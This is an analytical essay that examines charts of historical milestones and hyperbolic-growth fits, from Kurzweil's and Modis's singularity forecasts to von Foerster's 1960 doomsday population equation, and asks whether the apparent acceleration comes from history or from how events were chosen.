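World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) criticises the "Countdown" chart for what it leaves out. The chart's biological entries lead towards humans and omit intelligent dolphins, parrots and wolves, as well as mass extinctions and the repopulations that followed. Its technology includes the personal computer but not nuclear weapons, aircraft or the Moon landings. The post also brings up the steam engine of the ancient world, which found little use because human labour was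 cheap. Any list of inventions faces the problem of which date to use, since steam power belongs almost two thousand years ago if a milestone is the first working device, but in the eighteenth or nineteenth century if it is the moment when the device changed people's lives.

Adding the missing events would not always change the apparent acceleration in the same direction, however. Adding the mass extinctions would shorten some gaps in the distant past and make the acceleration look weaker, while adding the Moon landings would shorten a gap in the twentieth century and make it look stronger. The complaint also applies less well to Modis, whose clusters include aircraft, nuclear energy, Sputnik and the extinction of the dinosaurs. But the omissions do show that the charts have no rule for which events count. Without one, nobody can tell whether a list is complete, and a gap on a chart may only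 mean that its maker left something out.

### Galaxies and the Internet on one list

Some readers doubt that the formation of galaxies belongs on the same list as the Internet, since no single mechanism obviously connects them. Stars formed through gravity, animals evolved through natural selection, and people invented printing and taught it to one another. A straight line through all of these might be evidence of a very general law of development, or evidence that the same kind of person chose all the entries.

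Modis replies that the mixture makes little difference. If he drops the first two milestones and begins with the Solar System and the origin of life, the fitted curves change "only imperceptibly". He says that even a list restricted to human milestones would not give a significantly different fit.

Dropping the first twelve milestones on Modis's list, from the Big Bang to the split between chimpanzees and humans, could hardly change a curve fitted to the running total of complexity. In his calculation, the complexity that a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the gap after it, so the milestones with the shortest gaps dominate the total. The last two for which he can calculate a value, modern physics and the transistor, supply about 75 per cent of all the complexity on the list, and the last four supply 95 per cent. The first twelve together supply about a thousandth of one per cent.

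The reply is no more helpful on the log-log chart, where every point has the same weight, because removing one end of a straight line leaves the rest where it was. Someone who chooses events at equal logarithmic intervals will get the same pattern whether the list starts at the Big Bang, the first stone tools or the fall of Rome. The selection argument therefore predicts the result that Modis offers as a defence.

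The acceleration remained when Modis looked at human history alone, so it doesn't depend on comparing slow cosmic events with fast human ones, unlike the acceleration in the invented list with two flat rows. The pattern within human history therefore needs its own explanation, whether in the events or in the choice of events.

### Thirteen lists, one present

Perhaps the most persuasive defence of the charts is that different people keep arriving at the same curve, as Modis and Panov did without copying each other.

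This agreement is good evidence against personal bias, because if Modis had distorted his list to fit a theory, there would be no reason to expect the same distortion in Panov's. It is much weaker evidence against a bias that everyone shares. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and presumably subject to similar biases, and that people in past ages might have held quite different views. If every list gave too much weight to recent events, the lists would still agree, and adding another with the same bias would not correct it.

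Any list that runs from billions of years ago to the recent past, with entries at every scale in between, will have a slope close to 1, so two lists that share this slope may have little else in common. Their agreement would mean more if both departed from the line in the same places, for instance with an unusually long gap between events at the same date. Korotayev found only a weak correlation between the dates of Modis's and Panov's milestones from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, a period that contains many of them.

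The disagreement over events also undermines the claim that the lists contain the milestones of maximum importance, which is how Modis justifies giving them all equal weight. If history contained only twenty or thirty turning points of the greatest importance, two careful people ought to find mostly the same ones, and Modis and Panov often didn't. The alternative is that history contains many events of similar importance and each author took a sample. Two samples from an accelerating history could well give the same curve with different events, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the acceleration is false. But it does mean that the authors had plenty of events to choose from, which is when a habit of spacing them evenly could most affect the curve.

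### A test with older lists

If the acceleration is in the events, the milestones should get closer together towards a fixed date, whenever the list was written, but if it is in the choice of events, they should get closer together towards the date of writing. We can't tell which is true from today's lists, because they were written close to the date on which the supposed acceleration converges. A list written in an earlier century would not have this problem.

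The difference should be large. The table below assumes the density of Modis's list, 1.24 milestones per e-fold, and, for simplicity, a real acceleration that converges on the year 2000. It shows how many milestones an author should find in the century before writing, excluding the last five years, as Modis's list does.

| Year of writing | Acceleration in the events | Acceleration in the choice |
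|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 1700 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 1800 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 1900 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

An author in 1800 with no bias towards the present would have had about an even chance of listing at least one milestone from the eighteenth century. If authors in 1800 typically listed three or four milestones from the previous hundred years, and authors in 1600 and 1700 did the same, most of the pattern in our own lists would probably come from how authors choose events. The two columns are identical in the last row, so collecting more lists from around 2000 does not help to tell the two explanations apart.

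Researchers could also use old lists to measure collective forgetting directly, by counting how many sixteenth-century events appear on lists from 1600, 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000. The events stay the same, so any decline must come from the list-makers. If the number fell roughly in inverse proportion to the age of the events, forgetting could account for the entire straight line. If it hardly fell, the selection argument would be much weaker. If the result was somewhere in between, researchers could correct a modern list for forgetting and see how much acceleration remained.

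The test has practical difficulties. Before the nineteenth century, most European chronologies gave the world an age of only a few thousand years, so the comparison would have to leave out cosmic and biological history. Authors in 1600 cared more about kings and prophets than about inventions, so a change in interests could be mistaken for forgetting. The lists would also need similar lengths, or at least similar standards for inclusion, because a longer list has shorter gaps everywhere. Priestley's *Chart of Biography* would be one place to start, although it records people's lives instead of events.

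The acceleration could well lie partly in the events and partly in the choice of events. The *Special Present fallacy* post suggests that world population growth drove most of the acceleration of the last two thousand years, since more people make more discoveries, and that a bias towards the present added to it. The post offers this only as a hunch, and its author doubted that checking it against such sparse and arbitrary lists was worth the trouble.

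## Can the trend be projected into the future?

The milestone lists end in the 1990s, but the trend line can be continued past them. The blogger Kevin Drum tried this soon after Kurzweil's book came out, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. He agreed with Kurzweil that computers would match the human brain in about 20 years, but objected that the log-log "Countdown to Singularity" chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the present. When he continued its straight line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. They were not arriving that often, and he asked why the Singularity was still 40 years away.

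### A chart that always points to now

Drum's result follows from the slope of the line. Each gap is roughly half the time since the milestone, so a milestone from 30 years ago should have a gap of about 15 years, and one from two weeks ago should have a gap of about a week. The gap shrinks toward zero as the line approaches the present.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that Drum's chart would have looked the same if drawn at almost any time. A chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800, and one drawn in 3006 would put it in 3006.

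Kelly also used Philip Winston's drawings of an exponential curve on linear axes. The curve looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge. Ten years later, on a chart with a taller scale, that part looks nearly flat and the curve looks almost vertical at the new edge. The drawings show that an exponential curve has no special date, whereas the Franklin example shows what happens when the zero point of a logarithmic axis is the present. Neither argument rules out a hyperbolic curve with a special date that stays fixed as the observer approaches it.

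Kurzweil answered Drum by email and Kelly in an essay, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), which called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". The log-log charts show only that change has accelerated in the past, and a straight line on a logarithmic time axis can't be continued.

A logarithmic axis of years before the present can't show the future. It can't even reach the present, however long the paper is. In 2005, an event in 2045 was "minus 40 years ago", and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

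But Drum extended the trend only to a month before the present. The 30 years he added were already history, so it was fair to ask whether milestones had followed the line during them. The problem was that the chart's zero point was 2005, which makes the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing that year. Neither Drum nor Kurzweil believed that would happen. If the countdown instead ends in 2045 and each milestone uses up half the remaining time, the gap in 2005 is about 20 years, so a few decades without a milestone would not be surprising.

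### The chart that Kurzweil would extend

Kurzweil accepts a projection only on a semi-log chart, with time on the linear axis, and only if the technologies behind the trend won't run into a limit. His example is a chart of how long communication technologies took to reach mass use. Continuing a straight line on such a chart assumes the percentage rate of change stays the same.

An exponential never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil says he never meant that anything would. His "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past. He agrees with Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argues that its effects change as it grows. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Growth from 10 million to 20 million was also a doubling, but it had far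 greater consequences.

This is a reasonable defence of the computing-power forecast on which Kurzweil bases his date of 2045. It doesn't apply to the milestones, because the gaps between them don't form a straight line on a semi-log chart. On Modis's list, the gaps were halving about every 1,900 years around the time of the first writing, every 230 years after the Renaissance, and every 95 years after the Industrial Revolution. The halving time then rose to about 330 years, because the last two gaps are nearly equal.

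Fitting a straight line therefore requires choosing a stretch of history. From the gap after the Renaissance (316 years) to the gap after the transistor (45 years), the gap between milestones halved every 174 years on average. If that trend continued, the next milestone after the Internet would come in about 2033 and the one after that in about 2065. Milestones wouldn't be a year apart until about 2900. So on the kind of chart that Kurzweil considers valid, the milestones show history accelerating slowly, with nothing special happening in 2045.

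### A countdown to an unknown date

Korotayev projects the log-log line by measuring time back from an unknown future date, t*, instead of from the present. He picks the value of t* that makes the points fit the line best.

He first turns each gap into a milestone rate. Modis's list has 316 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, which is 0.0032 milestones per year. He then plots each rate against the number of years from the earlier milestone to t*, fits a power law, and picks the t* with the smallest squared errors. After he rounds the exponents to 1, the results are

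Modis's list: milestone rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t), with R² = 0.9989

Panov's list: milestone rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t), with R² = 0.9991

where t is the year. Both are hyperbolic growth. According to the first formula, there was about one milestone per century 200 years before 2029, one per thousand years 2,000 years before it, and one per billion years 2 billion years before it. An exponential curve does far worse. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a republication with the same conclusions, gives it an R² of only 0.28 for Modis's list.

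Taken literally, the first formula puts the next milestones after the Internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. Korotayev doesn't take it literally; he thinks 2029 is near an inflection point, after which development will slow in the long run.

Korotayev thinks that the slowdown in milestones has begun, mainly because of an analogy with the world's population. Until the early 1970s, population followed the same kind of curve, which would have reached infinity in about 2027. Growth then fell behind the curve, decades before that date. He sees the milestones as part of the same process, and points out that others who calculated such dates came to similar conclusions. Sergey Grinchenko put the singularity in 1981 and treated the years since as a period of deceleration. Panov calculated a date of 2004 and went on to study the slowing of science and technology.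 David LePoire suggests several causes of the slowdown, including more expensive energy and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics.

A slowdown is more believable than infinitely many milestones by 2029, but the fit doesn't show one. Neither list has a gap that starts after 1950, so a slowdown since the 1970s could only have lengthened the last gap on each. Korotayev's formulas give 38 years for that gap on Modis's list and 41 on Panov's. The actual gaps are 45 and 41 years, which is little sign of a slowdown. Evidence for one has to come from population and economic figures, and how far it applies to milestones depends on whether they are part of the same process as population and economic growth.

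### What the constant measures

Korotayev was struck by how similar the two formulas are. Despite his complaints about the lists, he began to take them seriously when he saw the fits. The similarity is less surprising once we work out what the constant C, the numerator, represents.

If each milestone is r times as far from t* as the next, the gap after a milestone x years before t* is x(1 − 1/r), just as with even spacing on the charts that count back from the present. One divided by that gap is

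milestone rate = [r/(r − 1)] × (1/x)

This is Korotayev's formula, with C = r/(r − 1), so C is 2 when r is 2. A value of C near 2 therefore means only that the time remaining before t* roughly halves from one milestone to the next, whether history or the list-maker produced that spacing.

The two constants are also further apart than they look, because Korotayev rounds the exponents from 1.003 and 1.01 to 1 without recalculating C. Over billions of years, an extra 0.01 in the exponent makes a difference of about 25 per cent. With the exponent fixed at exactly 1, C is 1.97 for Modis's list and 1.67 for Panov's. Each milestone on Modis's list then leaves 49 per cent of the remaining time, and each one on Panov's shorter list leaves 40 per cent.

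Even the choice of where to plot a rate affects C. Korotayev places each rate at the start of its gap. In a footnote, he reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin showing that C falls from about 2 towards 1 if the rate goes in the middle instead. For evenly spaced milestones, the formula becomes

C = (r + 1) / [2(r − 1)]

which gives 1.5 when r is 2, and 1.1 when r is 2.67, Panov's own estimate for his list. The entries haven't changed, so a value of C near 2 can't be a constant of nature.

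### What an R² of 0.999 is worth

A high R² is easy to get when the data span so many powers of ten, as the invented list with two flat rows showed. If Modis's milestones had fallen at random in logarithmic time, at the same average density, the R² would still be about 0.97. Their regular spacing raises it to 0.999, and that regularity is probably due largely to how Modis merged the dates.

The poor result for the exponential model is also weak evidence. It shows that the milestone rate didn't grow by a constant percentage per year over 10 billion years, but any list of milestones evenly spaced in logarithmic time would fail the same test.

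Modis himself warns against relying on correlation, because two straight lines, one almost vertical and the other almost horizontal, are perfectly correlated even though neither describes the other well. He was discussing Kurzweil's chart of the American economy, but the warning is also useful for anyone who wants to read a date off a milestone chart.

Repeating Korotayev's fit to Modis's list with other dates shows how little the R² says about t*:

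| Assumed value of t* | Best exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.99 | 0.9986 |
| 2029 | 1.00 | 0.9989 |
| 2050 | 1.01 | 0.9988 |
| 2100 | 1.02 | 0.9984 |
| 2200 | 1.03 | 0.9973 |

Only the last few milestones have much influence on the estimate of t*, because most of the points are thousands or billions of years from any of these dates and moving t* by a century hardly shifts them on a logarithmic scale. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for t* runs from about 2002 to 2073. Even this range assumes that the gaps are independent and the entries are beyond dispute. If we leave out the last gap, the 45 years from the transistor to the Internet, the best estimate moves from 2029 to around 2005.

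The same difficulty arises with population data. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) calls identifying the singularity date "problematic" and discusses an earlier study that tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. The exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close enough to 1 to be consistent with a simple hyperbola, given the scatter in the data.

We can also use the method to check Kelly's claim about Franklin. With only the milestones up to the Industrial Revolution, the best value of t* is around 2100, and any date from 1900 to 2300 gives an R² above 0.998. So a hyperbolic fit doesn't have to point to the year in which someone makes it. But this test uses a list from the year 2000, cut off at the Industrial Revolution. Franklin's own list might have included several more eighteenth-century milestones, which would have pulled the date towards his own time.

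### Counting milestones instead of years

Modis projects the same list without using years on the horizontal axis. He numbers the milestones from 1 to 28 and plots the complexity that each one added, which on his definition is inversely proportional to the gap that follows. He then fits two curves. One is an exponential, in which each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. The other is the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of logistic growth:

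complexity added = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

Here n is the milestone number, n₀ is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the total the process will eventually add. Well before the peak, the curve is nearly exponential. After the peak, each milestone adds less than the last.

Modis gets dates from the curves by converting complexity back into the gaps between milestones. In his units, the complexity a milestone adds is one divided by the number of years until the next one, so a value of 0.0223 for milestone 29 puts milestone 30 about 45 years later.

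| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential fit leads to a mathematical singularity because it is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in years. According to Modis, it implies a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The curve is essentially the same as Korotayev's, but with an earlier singularity.

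Modis prefers the logistic because he thinks all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. Early on, though, an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. By his calculation, the exponential is still only 15 per cent above the matching S-curve when the process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling.

The milestones give little reason to prefer either of Modis's two curves, the exponential or the logistic. Both fit about equally well except at the last point. The exponential implies a gap of about 29 years after the transistor, while the actual gap to the Internet was 45. Modis admits that the slightly better fit and the position of this point are "weak arguments" for the logistic. The same 45-year gap moves Korotayev's date by more than 20 years. If Modis had dated the Internet milestone to the early 1980s, when the network adopted its present protocols, the main difference between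 his two curves would have disappeared.

The logistic curve's symmetry produces some strange long-range forecasts. The curve peaks in the mid-1990s, so the future should mirror the past, with ever longer gaps between milestones. Modis concludes that the universe will end in roughly another 15 billion years. He thinks this doesn't really conflict with the expected end of the Solar System in about 5 billion years.

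### Who keeps the score?

Modis has been unusually willing to check his forecasts. In 2012, three years after the first milestone date predicted by the exponential fit, he saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone. About ten years later, he reported that all five predicted dates had passed without a milestone as important as the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He took this as evidence for the logistic fit, whose first predicted date was still in the future.

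But someone who favoured the exponential could have put the smartphone near 2009, gene editing with CRISPR near 2015 and mRNA vaccines near 2020. Modis would presumably reply that none of these matches the Internet. He mentions a woman who told him that Facebook was "just as important", and he doubts that people in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. He adds that they may not know what the Internet was either, which weakens the case for including it as a milestone.

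His own method would also make it hard to confirm the exponential forecast. The five dates span only 12 years, while his 1950 milestone combines events spanning 18 years. If five great breakthroughs had arrived between 2009 and 2021, he might well have merged them into one milestone in the same way.

The logistic forecast has the opposite problem. Almost anything could fulfil it, so it doesn't tell us much about the future. For 2033, Modis suggests a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and for 2078 he suggests teleportation or the creation of life. He also notes that the two future entries on Boyer's list, the devastation of the environment and the disappearance of humans, could fall in the same years.

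Modis dated his new milestone, AI, to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast of 2033. This puts it 28 years after the Internet, about halfway between the 38 years of the logistic forecast and the 14 of the exponential. He kept the logistic and refitted it to his shorter list of human milestones, which moved the forecast for the next milestone to between 2050 and 2052.

The peak has also moved. It fell on the Internet milestone in the original fit and lies about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI in the new one. Modis says that this reinforces his earlier conclusion that "we are sitting on top of the world". The shift could equally mean that the peak moves forward whenever he adds a milestone, much as Kelly said the singularity does.

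Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates for their opinions on the new list, and four scientists who saw it each suggested one or two additions. Another 25 of the 128 entries came from ChatGPT, and he checked and edited them. He counts an event as "major" if it appears at least twice in the data, which is the closest any of these lists comes to a rule. This test identifies the events that the sources agree on today, but nobody wrote down a rule in 2002 for deciding whether a later event had fulfilled a forecast.

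### Innovation by combination

Curve-fitting doesn't explain why milestones should come closer together. Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism based on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things come from combining existing ones, so every addition creates more possible combinations.

In their model, a system has M elements, and a combination of i elements succeeds in proportion to αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1. Larger combinations are therefore less likely to work. With three elements there are three single elements to modify, three pairs and one group of three, and the expected yield is

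3α + 3α² + α³ = (1 + α)³ − 1

For M elements, the rate of innovation is (1 + α)^M − 1, multiplied by a constant that sets the time scale. Once M is fairly large, each new element multiplies this rate by about 1 + α. The fitted values of α are 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

The rate is thus exponential in the number of milestones, as in Modis's exponential fit. If M grows smoothly, the rate over time is

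milestone rate = 1 / [1/ρ₀ − β(t − t₀)]

where ρ₀ is the rate at a starting date t₀, and β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. This is Korotayev's hyperbola again, with C equal to 1/β. The values of C are 1.95 and 1.64, close to what his method gives with an exponent of exactly 1.

The model gives a possible reason for hyperbolic growth, but the close fit is weak evidence that the reason is correct. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they allow combinations of every size. For population they allow only pairs, which makes the population itself hyperbolic instead of its growth rate. They chose each version to match a pattern that earlier authors had found. It is also unclear what it would mean to combine the Cambrian explosion with the first flowering plants.

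### Where the infinity comes from

Bellina and colleagues argue that only the continuous version of their model produces a singularity. In that version, each thousandth of a milestone immediately speeds up the arrival of the next thousandth, and this feedback drives the total to infinity at a definite date. A discrete version, which moves forward in steps of fixed length, adds a finite number of milestones at each step, so the total is finite at every date. They consider the discrete version closer to reality because real milestones are whole events.

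Growth is still very fast without the infinity. With α at 0.67 and the time-scale constant left out, a system of 10 elements grows to about 178 after one step, and the next step adds about 4 × 10³⁹ more.

For their forecasts, they use steps that last from one milestone to the next, so each rate is 1 + β, or about 1.51, times the one before. They get new milestones in 2045 and 2065, and point out that the second comes after 2058, when the continuous version becomes infinite. They conclude that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete model. But they stop after two milestones. Each gap in this series is 66 per cent of the one before, so if we continue it, the next milestones come in about 2078, 2086 and 2092, and infinitely many fit in before about 2103. The discrete model therefore still has a singularity, 45 years later than in the continuous version. A fixed minimum length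 for each step would remove it.

Modis counted his dates back from 2000. Using that year instead of 2020 moves the projected singularity from 2058 to 2038 and the next two milestones to 2025 and 2045.

The researchers don't put much faith in the dates. They give an error of about 18 years either way for Modis's list. For Panov's they get 2016, give or take three years, which they blame on the list's last usable gap starting in 1950. The same two lists have by now produced a variety of dates. The researchers also cite a calculation that, from the population data available in their own times, Charlemagne would have expected the singularity in 300 years and Napoleon in 30.

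| List | Who fitted the curve | Date of the mathematical singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis | Modis, exponential fit | about 2022 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues, with the starting point corrected | 2038 |

The differences within each list come entirely from the method. The search for such a date is much older than these lists. Korotayev traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated a date of 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

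Bellina and colleagues disagree with Korotayev about what the date would mean even if we knew it. Their model leaves out resource shortages and all other outside limits, which in reality would slow growth. The date at which the equation becomes infinite therefore has nothing to do with when growth will slow, which could be long before or long after. This seems right, because although Korotayev can argue that a hyperbola must break down before t*, the equation can't be used to predict when that will happen, or whether a gentle slowdown or a collapse will follow.

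### If the law were known exactly

Even if milestones follow a law of this kind and we know its constants, chance would make the date uncertain. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a model of AI research in which improvements arrive at random and each one raises the rate at which later ones arrive. If the feedback is strong enough, infinitely many improvements are certain to arrive in a finite time, but that time varies between runs of the model.

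They prove that the relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the date approaches. Let each average wait be q times the one before, where q is less than 1. Measured in units of the current average wait, the time remaining has

mean = 1 / (1 − q)

variance = 1 / (1 − q²)

If each wait is on average half as long as the last, the expected time left until the explosion is twice the average length of the next wait, and the standard deviation is about 58 per cent of that expected time. When the explosion is 2,000 years away on average, the standard deviation is about 1,150 years, and when it is 20 years away, about 12 years. A forecast made closer to the date therefore has a narrower range in years, but its uncertainty is still the same proportion of the expected time left.

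Modis's milestones are more regular than the random waits in this model, so in theory their countdown would be more predictable. That would help a forecaster only if the regularity came from history rather than from the merging of dates.

Li and colleagues also study versions in which a fixed time passes before an improvement can speed up research. This delay has a much larger effect. However short it is, it prevents the explosion, although growth can still be faster than exponential. Without a delay, if the strength of the feedback is uncertain and may be only just above the threshold, the explosion is certain to happen but the average wait for it is infinite.

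## Does the acceleration appear in things that can be counted?

Population, economic output and energy use give a better test of acceleration than milestones, which someone has to select. World population includes everyone alive at the time, and a person alive in 1500 counts as much as one alive today, so a preference for recent events can't explain any acceleration in population growth.

The early values are the least reliable. China took its first modern census in 1953, and for most of the past historians have to estimate populations from tax records, farmland and the remains of settlements. The published estimates compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 1 million to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, and from 170 million to 400 million for the year 1. Output is even harder to estimate, because it also requires a figure for income per head. In 1998, the economist Bradford De Long made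 the first estimates of world output over a million years. No records of income exist for most of that time, so De Long inferred it from population growth, assuming that people whose numbers grew faster were better off. A growth curve fitted to a series like this will partly reflect that assumption.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, whose schoolboy timeline had shown historical dates evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, also produced the best-known curve of population growth. For *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another.

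Biologists often assume that growth slows as a population becomes crowded, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. This gives logistic growth. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed that people are different, because they communicate and can cooperate against nature. A larger population would cooperate more effectively and so grow faster. In their equation the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population, and the result is hyperbolic growth:

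N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent.

On this curve, the population doubles in about half the time that remains before the end date. A doubling would take 34 years from 1960, 17 years from 1993 and about five months from the start of 2026. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

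The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and the two decimal places narrow it to about four days. The paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at the Rockefeller University, explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke. The paper gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Time magazine missed the joke in 1960, reporting that von Foerster was forecasting extinction "with earnest and scholarly equations".

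The paper also claims that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues mistook these margins of error for the time left, as if Charlemagne would have expected the end in about 1100. If the claim is right, it answers Kevin Kelly's objection that such curves always point to the present, since all three rulers could have predicted the same date, with an error of between a seventh and a quarter of the time remaining. But the paper doesn't show the calculation or say what figures Charlemagne would have used.

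### What happened to the prediction

*News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the years in which the population reached 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion. The last column of the table comes from the 1960 formula.

| Population | Year reached | Year by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1805 | 1838 |
| 2 billion | 1926 | 1933 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 2004 |
| 16 billion | – | 2015 |

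For decades, the forecast was too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula started to become less accurate in about 1993. DeGeurin (2026) calls the estimate "dead wrong" in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, while Shendruk (2026) says in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula was right until the 1990s. Both are fair, because the formula, with only three fitted numbers, gave good population estimates for 30 years but a useless end date.

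Other writers put the departure from the curve much earlier. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates it to 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s. The dates differ partly because the growth rate left the curve well before the population did. According to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent a year. The formula gave only 1.6 per cent for that year, so the population was pulling ahead of the curve. By about 1977 the formula's growth rate had caught up, at 2 per cent, and was still rising, while actual growth was falling. The population stayed above the curve until the 1990s, so the total alone would not have shown the change until then.

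The years in Hart's list show the same break without any fitting. The population took 121 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion and 48 years to go from 2 to 4. On a simple hyperbola, the next doubling would have taken 24 years and the one after it 12, with infinitely many completed by 2022. Instead, the population reached 8 billion in 2022, after another 48 years. Hart describes this as slowing down to "merely exponential growth", but the growth rate wasn't constant over the two 48-year doublings. It rose during the first and fell during most of the second.

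The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces the United Nations projection for 1 July of that year, 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83 per cent a year. The formula gives about 475 billion for 1 July. The UN figures are projections from its 2024 revision, not a count, but any plausible error in them is far smaller than this difference.

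The main cause of the slowdown was a fall in births. Hart gives an average of five children per woman in 1960 and 2.2 now. In Gibbs, Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper does consider smaller families. Its last page proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by bringing family size down to a little over two children. Von Foerster and colleagues expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families. The average is now close to their target, and in most countries governments didn't have to impose smaller families.

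*Science* marked the date with an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, on the model's originality, early success and failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the essay overlooks how tongue-in-cheek von Foerster's paper was. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says it was meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper's closing pages support this reading. If the forecast was meant to help prevent the event, it didn't exactly fail when the event didn't happen. Still, the model's good fit to two thousand years of data was no guide to the following seventy, and von Foerster seems to have known that it wouldn't be.

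Forecasters now disagree about when the population will peak. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) reports the UN's projection of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague, described by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), puts the peak at about 9 billion in 2056. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Victor Yakovenko, puts it at 8.23 billion in 2030. Yakovenko rounds off the top of the hyperbola, so that the population peaks on the date when it would have become infinite, and then falls symmetrically. The UN's figure for July 2026 is already above 8.23 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but they showed 8.06 billion in 2023, and the world has been adding about 70 million people a year. This peak therefore looks too low, and probably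 too early.

### One curve or several?

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted one hyperbola to world population from the year 1 onwards. The curve fits well from about 1700, when it gives 570 million people, close to modern estimates. For the year 1 it gives 95 million, little more than half the lowest figure in the Census Bureau's range. Von Foerster and colleagues also noted that, extended backwards, the curve reaches a single person about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

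Yakovenko finds three stages before the recent slowdown. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, the population grew roughly exponentially, nearly tripling every 2,800 years. It then grew somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700. If that second trend had continued, there would now be only 0.8 billion people, and the curve would not reach infinity until the year 3130. Only the years from about 1700 to 2000 fit the steep hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

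To find the stages, Yakovenko plots one divided by the population against the year on ordinary axes. If N = C/(t* − t), then

1/N = (t* − t)/C

which is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. The maker doesn't have to guess t* first, as on a log-log chart, and the line isn't forgiving about recent centuries. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) makes the same kind of plot and finds two separate hyperbolas.

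These results undermine the claim about Elizabeth I. Someone in 1700 with Yakovenko's data would have put the singularity eleven centuries after 2026, so the date seems to have become predictable only once industrial growth was under way. Even then the predicted date still varied, since *Hominid evolution* (2010) gets about 2040 from a curve that agrees with the data up to 2000.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

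In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed an explanation for the acceleration and tested it. His model takes one assumption from Thomas Malthus, that when people can produce more food, their numbers grow until income per person falls back to a fixed level. Population therefore follows technology. The model also assumes that new ideas come from people, and that any number of others can use an idea without using it up. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology improves in proportion to the number of people.

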